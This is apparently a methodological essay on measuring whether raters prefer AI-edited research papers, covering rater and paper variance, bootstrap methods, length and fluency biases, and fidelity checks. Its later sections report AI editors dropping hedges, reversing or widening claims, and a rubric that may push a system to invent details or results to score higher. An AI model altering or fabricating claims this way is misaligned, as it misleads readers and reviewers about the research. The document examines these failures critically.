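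The 9% depends on the shape of the curve, which can barely be tested with three votes per paper. The table compares the beta curve with two invented alternatives that have the same average.

| Assumed long-run shares | Papers with 3, 2, 1 and 0 votes for the revised version | Papers for which a large panel would prefer the original |
|---|---|---|
| Beta curve | 171, 122, 56, 15 | 9% |
| Half at 91%, half at 58% | 173, 118, 60, 14 | None |
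| A fifth at 49%, half at 72%, the rest at 95.5% | 172, 119, 59, 14 | 20%, all narrowly |
| Observed in APRES | 174, 113, 65, 12 | Unknown |

All three are close to the observed counts, and the invented ones are slightly closer than the beta curve. We therefore can't tell from these data whether a large panel would think APRES made any paper worse. Adding more papers with three votes each would not help much. An organiser would need many more votes on some of the papers, perhaps 15 on each of 50 chosen at random.

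### Raters who lean one way

Raters differ too. One may like short sentences and choose the revised version nearly every time, while another may distrust smooth prose and often pick the original. If a few raters cast all the votes, the vote share depends partly on which raters were chosen.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 12 raters judge 91 pairs each, and that the standard deviation of their personal rates is 12 percentage points. A fairly typical keen rater would then choose the revised version 86% of the time and a fairly typical sceptic 62%. The average of 12 such people has a standard error of

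12 / √12 = 3.5 percentage points

The uncertainty from differences between raters does not shrink when the same raters read more papers, because a sceptical rater tends to stay sceptical. Adding the uncertainty from the papers and from individual votes brings the total standard error to 3.8 points, and the interval for APRES would run from 67% to 82%. The 1,092 votes would then give only about as much precision as 135 independent votes.

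The number of raters, which Zhao and colleagues don't report, makes a large difference if their personal rates vary this much.

| Raters sharing the 1,092 votes | Votes each | 95% interval around 74.5%, if personal rates vary by 12 points |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 182 | ± 10.0 points |
| 12 | 91 | ± 7.4 |
| 28 | 39 | ± 5.3 |
| 91 | 12 | ± 3.8 |
| 364 | 3 | ± 3.1 |

Even the widest of these intervals stays far above 50%, so we can still conclude that raters preferred the revised versions. But the intervals are too wide to establish a difference from another system that scored 68% with its own small group of raters.

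To estimate how much raters differ, organisers calculate each rater's share from the actual votes and take the standard deviation of those shares. The result is a little too high, because the share of a rater with 91 votes would vary by about 4.6 points by chance. Subtracting the squares corrects for this. If the observed standard deviation is 12.8 points, the real one is √(12.8² − 4.6²), or about 12.

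The organisers should also vary which raters work together. If the same three people always form a panel, and all three tend to prefer the revised versions, their whole batch of papers will look much improved, and their shared taste will be mistaken for a difference between papers.

Someone who only wants to know what these 12 people thought can ignore this uncertainty. But the claim that "experts prefer the revised version" also covers people who did not take part, so anyone making it has to allow for the uncertainty.

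### Three editors and thirty judgements

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) clearly illustrates the problem of having very few human raters. The study used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before authors submit them to a journal. Ten manuscripts had two human reviews and the rest had one, for a total of 134. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every manuscript, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged each human review against the AI review of the same manuscript.

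GPT-5.5 judged each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that the AI review won all 132 pairs where the choice was the same in both orders. In the other two pairs, the choice changed with the order. GPT-5.5 is a single rater however many pairs it judges, so every comparison reflects the same preferences.

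King and Worthington therefore brought in other raters. In one check, Claude and GPT models took turns as reviewer and judge over 416 comparisons, and AI reviews won more than 90% whichever model was judging, according to 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press. In another, three former editors of major journals each judged ten randomly selected pairs of reviews. According to Turner's *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (2026), they did not know that an AI had written one review in each pair. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements.

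If we treat the judgements as 30 coin flips, the result is strong, with a 95% Wilson interval of 70% to 95%. But they come from only three people. 新智元 reports that one editor chose the AI review all ten times and that the editors agreed with one another 80% of the time. If 80% is the average over the three possible pairings of editors, only one pattern of votes fits: the editors unanimously chose the AI review in seven pairs of reviews, split two to one for it in two, and split two to one for the human review in one. The p-value then depends on what we count as one observation.

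| What is counted | Result for the AI review | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 26 of 30 | 0.00006 |
| Pairs of reviews, by majority | 9 of 10 | 0.02 |
| Editors who mostly chose the AI review | 3 of 3 | 0.25 |

The top row ignores all grouping and overstates the certainty. The bottom row accounts for the small number of editors but ignores how lopsided their votes were. A calculation between these extremes uses the share of times each of the three editors chose the AI review to estimate the preference of editors in general. The 1.96 in the usual formula becomes 4.3, because three shares give a poor idea of how much editors vary. If the other two editors each chose the AI review eight times, the interval for editors in general starts at 58%. If they chose it nine and seven times, it starts at 49%. The result is good evidence that these editors preferred the AI reviews, but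 thin evidence about how strongly other editors would.

The editors agreed with one another 80% of the time, but their kappa is only 0.13 because they chose the AI review so often. 新智元 also emphasizes that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often (87%) than with one another. GPT-5.5 chose the AI review almost every time, so its agreement with the editors just reflects how often they chose the AI review (26 out of 30).

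More editors would narrow the interval, but they would not correct a weakness they all share. These three had not read the manuscripts. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, argues that without a close reading they could not judge how deeply a review engaged with the science. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reports a related criticism, that the editors were probably not specialists in the papers' fields. If thoroughness impresses non-specialists more than it should, adding more non-specialists would not remove that bias.

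### A model with paper and rater effects

When organisers know who cast each vote, they can estimate both kinds of grouping at once with a *mixed-effects logistic model*. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that the revised version wins divided by the chance that it loses. Log-odds of 0 correspond to 50%, and they have no upper or lower limit, so adding effects together can never produce a share above 100%. If s is the chance that rater j chooses the revised version of paper i, the model is

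log(s / (1 − s)) = β + aᵢ + bⱼ

Here β is the overall lean, aᵢ is the effect of the paper and bⱼ is the effect of the rater. The model assumes that both effects follow bell curves centred on zero, and estimates the width of each curve.

Suppose β is 1.07, which corresponds to a 74.5% chance that a rater prefers the revised version. A paper that the AI system edited less successfully might have an effect of −1, which lowers the log-odds to 0.07 and the chance to 52%. If a rater who tends to favor revised versions, with an effect of +0.5, judges that paper, the log-odds are 0.57 and the chance is 64%.

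In R, the lme4 package fits the model with one line:

`glmer(vote ~ 1 + (1 | paper) + (1 | rater), family = binomial)`

If you replace the 1 after the tilde with a variable for the side of the screen, the model also estimates raters' tendency to pick one side. With a variable for the type of paper, you can test whether editing helps borderline papers more.

People often misread β, which describes a typical rater judging a typical paper. The share it implies is further from 50% than the vote share. If paper effects have a standard deviation of 1 and rater effects 0.7, a β of about 1.32 implies 79% for the typical rater and paper, but a vote share of 74.5%. Organisers should therefore convert the model's results to an average over papers and raters before they report a percentage. People also often misread the estimate of rater variation when there are few raters. With five or six, the software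 may put it at exactly zero, which usually means that there are too few data to measure it, not that the raters are identical.

Nobody can fit this model to the published APRES table because it does not link votes to raters. A file with one row per vote, giving the paper, an anonymous rater number, the side and the choice, would be enough to fit the model.

### Resampling papers and raters

The *bootstrap* doesn't rely on a bell curve. It treats the data as a stand-in for the population they came from, draws many new samples from them, and measures how much the result changes. The simplest version draws single votes at random, which breaks up the groups and treats all the votes as independent.

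Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studies a version that draws papers and raters separately. For 364 papers and 12 raters it works like this:

1. Draw 364 papers at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some papers appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw 12 raters in the same way, independently of the papers.
3. Keep every vote that a drawn rater cast on a drawn paper. If the draw includes a paper twice and a rater three times, count that rater's vote on that paper six times.
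4. Calculate the vote share among the votes kept.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 at least 2,000 times and sort the results. The 95% interval runs from the value 2.5% of the way up the list to the value 97.5% of the way up.

*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) describes the multiplying rule in step 3. It calculates that each observation has about a 40% chance of appearing in a given draw.

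No resampling method of this kind can be exactly right. Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that none gives an unbiased variance when the data have two crossed groupings, meaning that raters judge many papers and papers have many raters. Owen's version errs on the safe side. For N votes, Owen gives the true variance of the average as

(ν₁ × paper variance + ν₂ × rater variance + leftover variance) / N

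where ν₁ is the average number of votes that share a paper with a given vote, counting the vote itself, and ν₂ is the same for raters. In APRES ν₁ is 3, and with 12 raters ν₂ would be 91. Resampling single votes behaves as if both were 1. Resampling papers and raters adds 2 to each and triples the leftover variance, which is the part that neither the paper nor the rater explains.

Resampling single votes can greatly understate the variance. Owen and Eckles (2012), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, analyze about 100 million film ratings from Netflix, where ν is 646 for customers and about 56,200 for films. If ratings varied only because films differed, the simple bootstrap, which resamples single ratings, would understate the variance by a factor of 56,200. The two-way version overstates it by at most a factor of three.

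A preference test with three votes per paper comes close to that worst case, because most of the variation in single votes is leftover. With 12 raters whose rates vary by 12 points, rater differences dominate and the two-way bootstrap gives a standard error of about 4 points when the true figure is 3.8. But with 364 raters casting three votes each, it gives 2.4 when the true figure is 1.6. Organisers in that position can use a correction that Owen mentions, which is to run both bootstraps and subtract twice the single-vote variance from the two-way variance. The result is occasionally negative in small datasets, and the wider interval is then the one to report.

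### More papers or more raters

The same formula tells organisers how to spend a budget. With P papers, R raters and N votes, all shared out evenly, it becomes

variance of the vote share = paper variance / P + rater variance / R + leftover variance / N

Using the APRES figures, and setting rater differences aside for a moment, 1,092 votes could be arranged in several ways.

| Papers | Raters per paper | Standard error of the vote share |
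|---|---|---|
| 1,092 | 1 | 1.3 points |
| 546 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 364 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 156 | 7 | 1.8 |
| 52 | 21 | 2.6 |

One rater per paper is the most precise arrangement, but the loss from using two or three is small. Once the cost of preparing each pair is counted too, the best number of raters per paper is

√[(cost of preparing a pair / cost of a vote) × (1 − kappa) / kappa]

With a kappa of 0.143, the last fraction is 6. If preparing a pair costs as much as one vote, the formula gives 2.4, so two or three raters are about right. If preparing a pair costs four times as much as a vote, it gives about five.

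The number of different raters usually matters more than the number of papers or the number of votes on each. In the example with 12 raters, doubling the papers to 728 and keeping three votes on each would double everyone's reading and lower the standard error only from 3.8 to 3.6 points. Spreading the original 1,092 votes over 24 raters would lower it to 2.8 with no extra reading. Recruiting and training 12 more people takes extra work, but a test with only a handful of raters gains little from any other improvement.

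With only one vote per paper, nobody can calculate kappa or estimate how many papers the editing made worse, and the standard error doesn't show this drawback. A reasonable compromise is to have one rater judge most of the papers and a larger panel judge a random subset, chosen before the voting starts.

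## What raters respond to when they prefer a revision

An AI editor usually makes many changes at once, such as shortening sentences, reordering paragraphs, adding explanations and making claims sound bolder, but a rater casts a single vote on all of them. Some of these changes help readers follow the paper, such as adding a missing definition, while others may only impress them, such as calling an unchanged result "remarkable".

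A revision helps if readers understand more, or understand the same amount with less effort. A vote doesn't measure this directly, because readers can find a text easy to follow without understanding it.

### The reasons raters give

Zhao and colleagues asked raters to explain their votes, but reported the reasons only as a word cloud, which shows the most frequent words in the largest type.

The word cloud is very weak evidence of why raters preferred the revisions. It includes only reasons for preferring the revised version, so it leaves out the other 279 votes. It also drops context, so "too much detail" and "more useful detail" both make "detail" larger. Raters got much of their vocabulary from the guidelines, where they were asked to give reasons that refer to the printed criteria and shown a model answer that praises a text as "far more direct and concise". A rater who liked a text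 for some other reason might well have written that it was clear or concise.

Raters give their reasons after they choose, so those reasons may not be what led to the choice. For example, a rater drawn to a longer version may sincerely call it more thorough. Changing one property of a text and seeing whether the votes change is more informative than asking raters why they chose.

### Clarity and organisation

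Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, collected readability ratings for abstracts of 45 published computer science papers. Their participants had a background in the field, and most were students. Some received the published abstract, and others received one that GPT-4o had written from passages of the paper. Participants who did not know the source gave the AI abstracts an average of 73.0 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the human ones 67.9.

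The five-point gap is small compared with the spread of the ratings, which had standard deviations of 20 for the AI abstracts and 23 for the human ones. If the ratings were normally distributed, a random rating of an AI abstract would be higher than a random rating of a human one about 57% of the time. The AI abstracts' share of votes in a side-by-side test could be higher, because raters would see both versions and could notice a small, consistent difference. GPT-4o wrote the AI abstracts from scratch, so the ratings are indirect evidence about editing.

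In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026) used software to measure features of the same abstracts. The AI abstracts did better on "agency", which is how easily a reader can see who does what in a sentence, and on "structure", which is how directly a sentence reaches its main parts. They did worse on "coherence", which is how well the sentences connect and introduce new information. Each gap was about half a standard deviation.

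Readers gave higher readability ratings to abstracts that software scored as having better sentences but weaker links between them. This is only a hint, because the software counts grammatical features and does not test understanding. If the same holds for whole papers, raters may reward an editor that polishes each paragraph but loosens the argument connecting them. Raters who see only excerpts would be unlikely to notice the looser argument.

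The gain also depends on the quality of the original. AI editing brought the weakest abstracts up to average and made strong ones worse, according to the same software measures.

### Fluency

Fluent prose reads smoothly, whether or not it is well organised or informative. To study fluency in research papers, Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, took one paragraph, usually from the introduction, from each of 3,000 papers on language processing published in 2022. They had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, revise each paragraph using one of ten prompts based on those their colleagues and students used for their own writing.

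Twenty experts in the field rated 200 pairs of original and improved paragraphs for clarity, authenticity, trustworthiness and excitement. Overall, they found the improved paragraphs more understandable and more exciting, even though they expressed negative attitudes towards language models.

Across the full set, the AI's paragraphs used longer and more complex words than the originals, and a narrower range of words. The experts probably found them easier to read for other reasons, such as cleaner grammar or smoother transitions.

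Raters can also prefer a fluent text because it seems human. Read's *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* discusses a 2024 study by Porter and Machery in which people tried to tell AI poems from human ones. They were right 46.6% of the time, worse than chance. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were simpler, so non-experts liked them better and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for AI incoherence.

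Read argues that people want to prefer human writing, so they decide which text sounds human and then choose it. If so, their votes depend on what they currently think AI sounds like. Once they learn to recognize AI writing, they may start to prefer clumsier prose, and a system's vote share could fall even if its revisions stayed the same.

That is an argument rather than an experimental finding, and it may not apply to research papers. In the study by Akpinar and colleagues, labels pushed votes towards AI-edited abstracts, so researchers don't always prefer the human text. But the argument is a good reason to record the year of a preference test.

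### Length

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 practising lawyers judge documents that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had written for 30 legal tasks, using prompts that asked for excellent, good or intermediate work. When lawyers compared two documents, they chose the one meant to be better 67% of the time. But that document was also longer in 99% of the comparisons, so the lawyers may have been responding to quality, length or both.

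To separate the two, Yang and colleagues reversed the difference in length. They kept each excellent document and had the model write a new version of the weaker one. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version had to have about 1,400. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of their earlier pairs again with the new versions. The excellent document's share of the votes fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

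Yang and colleagues use a simple model to split the original advantage into two parts. Suppose being longer adds L percentage points to the excellent document's share, being shorter takes away L points, and everything else about it adds Q points. Then

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

Adding the equations gives Q = 7.0, and subtracting them gives L = 13.3. At equal length, the excellent document would win about 57% of the votes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 51% to 63%. Length accounted for about two-thirds of its original lead over 50%.

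The size of the difference in length mattered little. In the original comparisons, lawyers chose the better document 64% of the time when the two differed by at most 337 words, and 66% of the time when they differed by at least 962. They seem to have responded more to which document was longer than to how much longer it was.

The lawyers were not necessarily biased, since a longer legal memo may cover more exceptions, and the new versions of the weaker documents may have gained useful analysis along with the words. But the median comparison took less than two minutes, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have worked this fast partly by using shortcuts such as favouring the longer document. Raters who skim two versions of a research paper could easily do the same.

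AI judges also tend to prefer longer text. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four AI judges compared summaries of news-length articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average.

Zhao and colleagues do not report the word counts of their two versions. If the revised versions were longer, their length may have inflated their 74.5% vote share. If they were shorter, raters may have preferred them despite the difference in length, or because the guidelines recommend concise writing.

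### Confident wording and formatting

The improved paragraphs in Miletić and Falk's study described the same research as the originals, so the extra excitement must have come from the writing. More exciting writing can be useful when a dull paragraph hides an important result, but it is harmful when "may improve accuracy" becomes "improves accuracy". Neither Miletić and Falk nor Yang and colleagues varied the confidence of the wording separately, so their results don't show how many votes more confident wording adds.

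In APRES, both the editor and the raters have a reason to favour stronger claims. The rubric calls for cautious interpretation, but it also scores papers on their potential for transformative impact and on whether their message is memorable. The system can't run new experiments, so it can raise those scores only by describing the same work differently. Under the guidelines, raters then consider whether one version makes the work's significance "more apparent and compelling".

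Organisers can test whether raters reward overstated claims by changing only the strength of the claims in a set of paragraphs. They then ask one group of raters which version is better and another group which version the evidence supports. If the first group prefers the bolder version and the second group chooses the more cautious one, raters are rewarding overstatement.

Headings, bold text and lists help readers find particular facts, but they can also make a disorganised text look tidy. Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between answers from two AI models, publishes rankings that adjust for these features and for length. Before their experiment began, Yang and colleagues refined the formatting with a lawyer who had more than 30 years of experience.

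Even when both versions of a paper use the same template, an AI editor can add subheadings and lists. Organisers can measure how much these affect votes by showing some raters both versions as plain paragraphs. If the revised version wins 75% of votes with its formatting and 65% without it, the formatting accounts for about ten points. Whether those points reflect a real benefit depends on how people use the paper, since headings help someone searching it more than someone reading it through.

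### Experts and general readers

Different readers can reach opposite verdicts on the same texts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared the votes of 28 readers with graduate training in writing (MFA) and 516 college-educated general readers. Both groups chose between passages by human writers and passages by AI models working only from a prompt.

| Readers | Odds ratio for the AI passage on writing quality | Agreement (kappa) on writing quality |
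|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| General | 1.82 | 0.08 |

The MFA-trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers chose the AI passages in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model. The MFA-trained readers also agreed with one another much more often than the general readers did.

However, experts do not always dislike AI prose. The paper's title refers to a different condition, in which readers preferred the output of an AI trained on copyrighted books to the work of expert human writers.

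In an experiment with models from 2024, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, took 200 AI-written paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction and prepared two edited versions of each, one by a professional writer and one by AI. Twelve professional writers ranked the original and the two edits without knowing how they differed, and were asked to ignore length. Three of them judged each set, which gave 600 rankings.

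| Version of the paragraph | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Edited by a professional writer | 1.5 |
| Edited by AI | 1.99 |
| Unedited AI text | 2.51 |

Judges ranked the writer's edit first 65% of the time and the unedited text last 60% of the time. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.505 on a scale from 0 to 1. They had all edited other paragraphs for the same project, using a shared list of faults such as clichés and overblown prose, so they probably agreed more about what counts as good editing than other writers would.

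The AI editor simplified overblown prose well but mostly failed to fix a lack of specific detail, which would also matter in a research paper. It ranked no higher when given the passages a human writer had marked as faulty, so the problem was rewriting them rather than finding them.

The literary results don't transfer directly to research papers. Fiction readers may enjoy an unusual phrase that would only slow down a reader of a methods section. The MFA-trained readers were experts in prose, whereas the raters in APRES were experts in machine learning and may judge prose much as other educated people do. Their kappa of 0.14 is closer to the general readers' than to the MFA-trained readers', although a low kappa can have other causes. A test could include professional science editors and report their votes separately.

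### Controls that separate the causes

Organisers can't tell which change led raters to prefer one version if they test only two. They can learn more by adding a third version or by making the two versions alike in one respect.

| Control | What raters compare | What it means if the AI revision still wins |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length | The original and an AI revision of the same length | Extra words don't explain the preference |
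| Human copy edit | The AI revision and a copy editor's revision of the same original | The AI offers more than ordinary editing |
| Style-only polish | The AI revision and a version with better grammar and phrasing only | Raters also value the other changes, such as those to organisation or framing |
| Matched style | Both versions after one model has rewritten them in the same style | The AI's characteristic prose doesn't explain the preference |

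Organisers can enforce a word limit as Yang and colleagues did, by accepting a document only if its length is within 5% of the target and having the model try again if it isn't.

The alternative is to let the length vary and adjust for it afterwards. Chen and colleagues used a method of this kind, called a *length-controlled win rate*, when an AI judge scored their revisions. A simplified version for human votes is

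log(s / (1 − s)) = β + γ × tanh(d / SD)

where s is the chance that the revised version wins, d is the number of words by which it is longer, and SD is the standard deviation of those differences across the pairs. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so 2,000 extra words count for little more than 1,000. That suits raters who, like the lawyers, notice which text is longer but not by how much.

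The software uses the votes to estimate β, the revised version's advantage at equal length, and γ, the effect of length. Setting the length difference d to zero then gives the share of votes the revised version would win if both versions were equally long. If β is 0.6 and γ is 0.5, the revised version wins 75% of votes when it is much longer but only 65% when the lengths match.

The adjustment works only if the revised version is longer in some pairs and shorter in others. In the lawyers' original comparisons, the better document was almost always longer, so no formula could have separated quality from length, and Yang and colleagues had to create new documents. Adjusting can also remove a real benefit, such as the value of a sentence the AI system added to explain a difficult term, by counting it as an effect of length.

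Human raters could be asked to compare the original paper with a padded copy instead of the revision. The padding would add words but no content, so their choices would help to show whether they prefer length or information. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested AI judges with padded texts and with texts that had lost content. Three judges leaned towards the padded text, while Claude leaned slightly against it. All four picked the complete text over the shortened one at least 88% of the time.

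In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, edits by professional writers ranked above the AI edits. Without the human edits, the rankings would have shown only that AI editing improves AI text. For research papers, the copy editor should work from the same original as the AI, with the same instructions and a realistic amount of time.

**Style.** Suppose the AI revision wins 75% of votes against the original, and a style-only polish wins 70%. If preferences simply add up on the log-odds scale, the AI revision should win about 56% against the polish:

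log(0.75 / 0.25) − log(0.70 / 0.30) = 1.10 − 0.85 = 0.25

Most of the AI system's advantage would then come from better sentences, which a cheaper tool could provide. Detecting the small remaining advantage with 80% power takes about 500 pairs, compared with 29 pairs for a preference share of 75%.

Matching the style also hides the phrases that would show raters which version the AI edited. But each rewrite can introduce errors, so each rewritten version needs to be checked against the text it came from.

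### Whether the preference is enough by itself

Someone who has run a preference test could object that none of this matters, because editing is meant to improve communication and the raters are the kind of people the paper is written for. If they find the revised version clearer, the editing has done its job. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ryba and colleagues that supports part of this argument. It found that papers in a more accessible style were more readable and gave readers better understanding and more confidence.

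The argument is strong for clarity. Readers benefit from a paper that takes less effort to read, even if they learn nothing extra from it and even if every other paper is equally clear. But if an AI system made every paper sound more exciting, readers would be no better at choosing which ones to read, and they would have to discount all the claims.

The argument is weaker for length. When the weaker legal documents were longer, lawyers chose them 56% of the time. Unless the extra words contained useful analysis, those votes went to documents that took longer to read and were no better. Readability ratings raise a similar doubt, since people gave higher ones to abstracts whose sentences were less well connected.

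The result from Ryba and colleagues may not extend to AI editing either. They studied a deliberately accessible style, whereas the AI editor in Miletić and Falk's study made the vocabulary more complex and still received higher ratings for clarity. Newer models may write more plainly, but organisers would need to check whether readers understand the revised versions better.

To test whether a revision helps readers, the organisers could recruit a separate group and show each person only one version of a paper, chosen at random. After reading, participants answer questions about the method, the main result and its limits without looking back, and the organisers record their reading time. Someone who has not seen the revision should write the questions from the original, so that the questions don't favour points the AI system emphasised. If readers of the revised version score higher, or get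 the same score in less time, the editing has helped them. If the scores and times are the same, a 75% vote share for the revision shows only that people like it more.

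## Errors and altered claims that the vote can miss

A revision can be easier to read than the original and still make the paper worse. If the AI system drops a hedge, changes a number, misdescribes a method or widens a claim, readers may learn something false from a clear sentence.

### A smoother passage that is false

Both passages below are invented. Suppose the first is accurate. The "baseline" is an existing method that the researchers compare theirs with.

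> **Original (invented):** On two of the five datasets, our method was more accurate than the baseline, by up to 3.1 points. We ran the baseline with its default settings. The gain may come from the new data filter.

> **Revised version (invented):** Our method beats a carefully tuned baseline by 3.1 points, thanks to the new data filter.

The revised version is less than half as long and easier to remember, but it is wrong in four ways.

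| Original | Revised version | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate on two of five datasets | More accurate, with no limit | Wider claim |
| By up to 3.1 points | By 3.1 points | The largest gain now looks like the usual one |
| Default settings | Carefully tuned | Wrong description of the method |
| May come from the filter | Thanks to the filter | Missing hedge |

Raters would probably find the second passage clearer, and they have no way to know that it is false. Blinding makes the error harder to catch, because a rater who sees "default settings" in one version and "carefully tuned" in the other doesn't know which version is the original, so can't tell which claim is right. Raters who read only an abstract also can't check the methods section.

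### How many errors readers find

People miss most errors even when looking for them. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues asked 260 readers to search the tables and figures of a published heart trial for discrepancies, meaning statements that can't both be true (*Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, 2015). Half the readers were medical students, and the rest included doctors, scientists and professors. The trial report had 39 discrepancies. For example, it reported 18.1% of a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the group. It also listed a fall from 1,546 to 1,539 as a change of −29.3.

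Each of the 260 readers could have found 39 discrepancies. Together they found 474 of a possible 10,140 (4.7%), or fewer than two per reader. The best reader found 26, but 161 readers (62%) found none, and only 30 found four or more. Even the most commonly noticed discrepancy was missed by 82% of readers. Readers who spent longer or had published more did only slightly better.

Many of the readers later said they had focused on the trial's conclusions or on comparing its two groups, rather than looking for discrepancies. Raters in a preference test, who aren't told to look for errors, are likely to read the same way.

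Peer reviewers find more errors, but still miss most of them. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, three papers with nine major errors planted in each. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some reviewers, chosen at random, had received training, which made little difference. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

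Reviewers who judged a paper more favorably found fewer errors in it. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection noticed that patients had been assigned to treatments in a biased way, compared with under 40% of the others. This is a reason to worry that raters who already prefer the smoother version may miss errors in it. It doesn't prove that liking a paper makes people less critical, because spotting the flaw is itself a good reason to reject the paper.

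Neither study reproduces the raters' task exactly. Raters see two versions side by side, so they can notice a difference that someone reading one text could not. But the errors in both studies could be detected from the text alone, while a false sentence from an AI editor may be fully consistent with the rest of the paper.

### How often AI editing changes the meaning

The closest measurement for research papers comes from *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (Yang and Wang, 2026). Yang and Wang needed AI rewrites of ICLR papers that changed only the presentation, but in a pilot, none of their 28 whole-paper rewrites passed their checks. The rewrites had changed hedges, altered claims of novelty, or presented things the researchers aimed to do as things they had done.

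Yang and Wang then had GPT-6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, rewrite one paragraph at a time, telling it to keep every number, hedge and claim of novelty unchanged. Of 4,712 rewritten paragraphs, 90.9% kept all their numbers, equations, citations and headings, but more than a fifth of those failed a second model's check for changes in meaning, leaving 70.5% that passed both checks.

If failures were independent, a failure rate of 29.5% per paragraph would leave only 3% of papers with ten rewritten paragraphs free of failures. However, Yang and Wang's strict rules counted adding or removing one "significantly" as a failure, so some of the failed rewrites may have been harmless.

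Repeated editing does more damage. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models make and then undo edits to real documents from 52 professional fields. For example, a model would split an accounting ledger into files by category and then merge them back together. A perfect editor would end up with the original document, so any difference is damage. After two edits, the three best models had lost between 3% and 6% of the content. After 20 edits, they had lost about 25%, mostly through a few severe errors.

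The 19 models included o1 and o3, which Zhao and colleagues also tested in APRES. Both lost about 14% or 15% of the content after two edits and 52% after 20. APRES repeats its editing for up to 120 rounds, so an error from an early round could survive into the final paper. But these percentages can't be used to predict losses in APRES, because rewording a paragraph is easier than reorganising a ledger, and APRES replaces selected passages instead of rewriting the whole document.

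Even light editing can change an argument. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021 and then revised after expert feedback. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to three AI models, with instructions ranging from general revision to correcting only the grammar.

Abdulhai and colleagues told a Claude Haiku model to fix only the grammar in a student's essay on self-driving cars. The student had argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready" for the cars. The model changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and deleted "perhaps". The essay still concluded that America was not ready, but the reason was now reversed.

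The researchers measured the changes across all the essays with software that places texts with similar meanings close together on a map. The students' own revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The models moved the essays further, and mostly in the same direction, even when asked for minimal edits. Distance on the map partly reflects wording, so it doesn't show how many statements became false. The study also used student essays, and a model may edit a research paper more carefully.

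*SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in machine learning abstracts after language models arrived, a drop of 23%. AI editors removing hedges could explain this, but authors may also have become bolder for other reasons.

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) notes that confident language does not by itself show that a claim is overstated, and it judges qualifications against the material the writer had to work from. Someone therefore has to compare each changed claim with the original and with the evidence, rather than only count the hedges in the revised version.

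### What the restrictions in APRES left open

Zhao and colleagues say that the model "could have inadvertently introduced subtle inaccuracies", such as a changed value in a results table or a description of the method that no longer matches the experiment. They restricted the editing, but each restriction still allows some errors.

| Restriction | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
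| Edits as search-and-replace blocks | Drastic shortening and untracked changes | A false sentence inside a replaced passage |
| No edits to tables | Changed values in the tables | Changed values in the text, or text that misreports a table |
| An instruction not to change "the core data, findings, or results" | Some changes, if the model obeys | Dropped hedges and bolder framing, which the instruction doesn't mention |

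The system also can't see figures, so it may rewrite a sentence about a graph without knowing what the graph shows.

The rubric may also encourage the AI system to make things up. It rewards papers for describing the method in enough detail for others to repeat it, justifying every choice and testing how robust the results are. If the original paper leaves any of this out, the system can earn those points only by inventing details or even results.

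The raters' guidelines included a question about whether one version contained "apparent technical inaccuracies", but the same sentence guaranteed that both versions made the same contribution. A rater who trusted that guarantee had little reason to look for altered claims.

Zhao and colleagues don't report how many claims were altered, so readers can't tell how many of the 287 winning revisions contain a false statement. They provide a few papers before and after revision, which outsiders could check.

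### A fidelity check, step by step

The organisers should run the check on the final revisions, ideally before anyone votes. If they can't check every paper, it is better to check a random sample completely than to skim them all.

A check for altered claims can start with a list of every changed sentence, which comparison software can help produce. The list should include deleted sentences, because nothing in the revised version shows that a limitation was removed. It should also include moved sentences, because a phrase such as "this improvement" may refer to something else in its new position.

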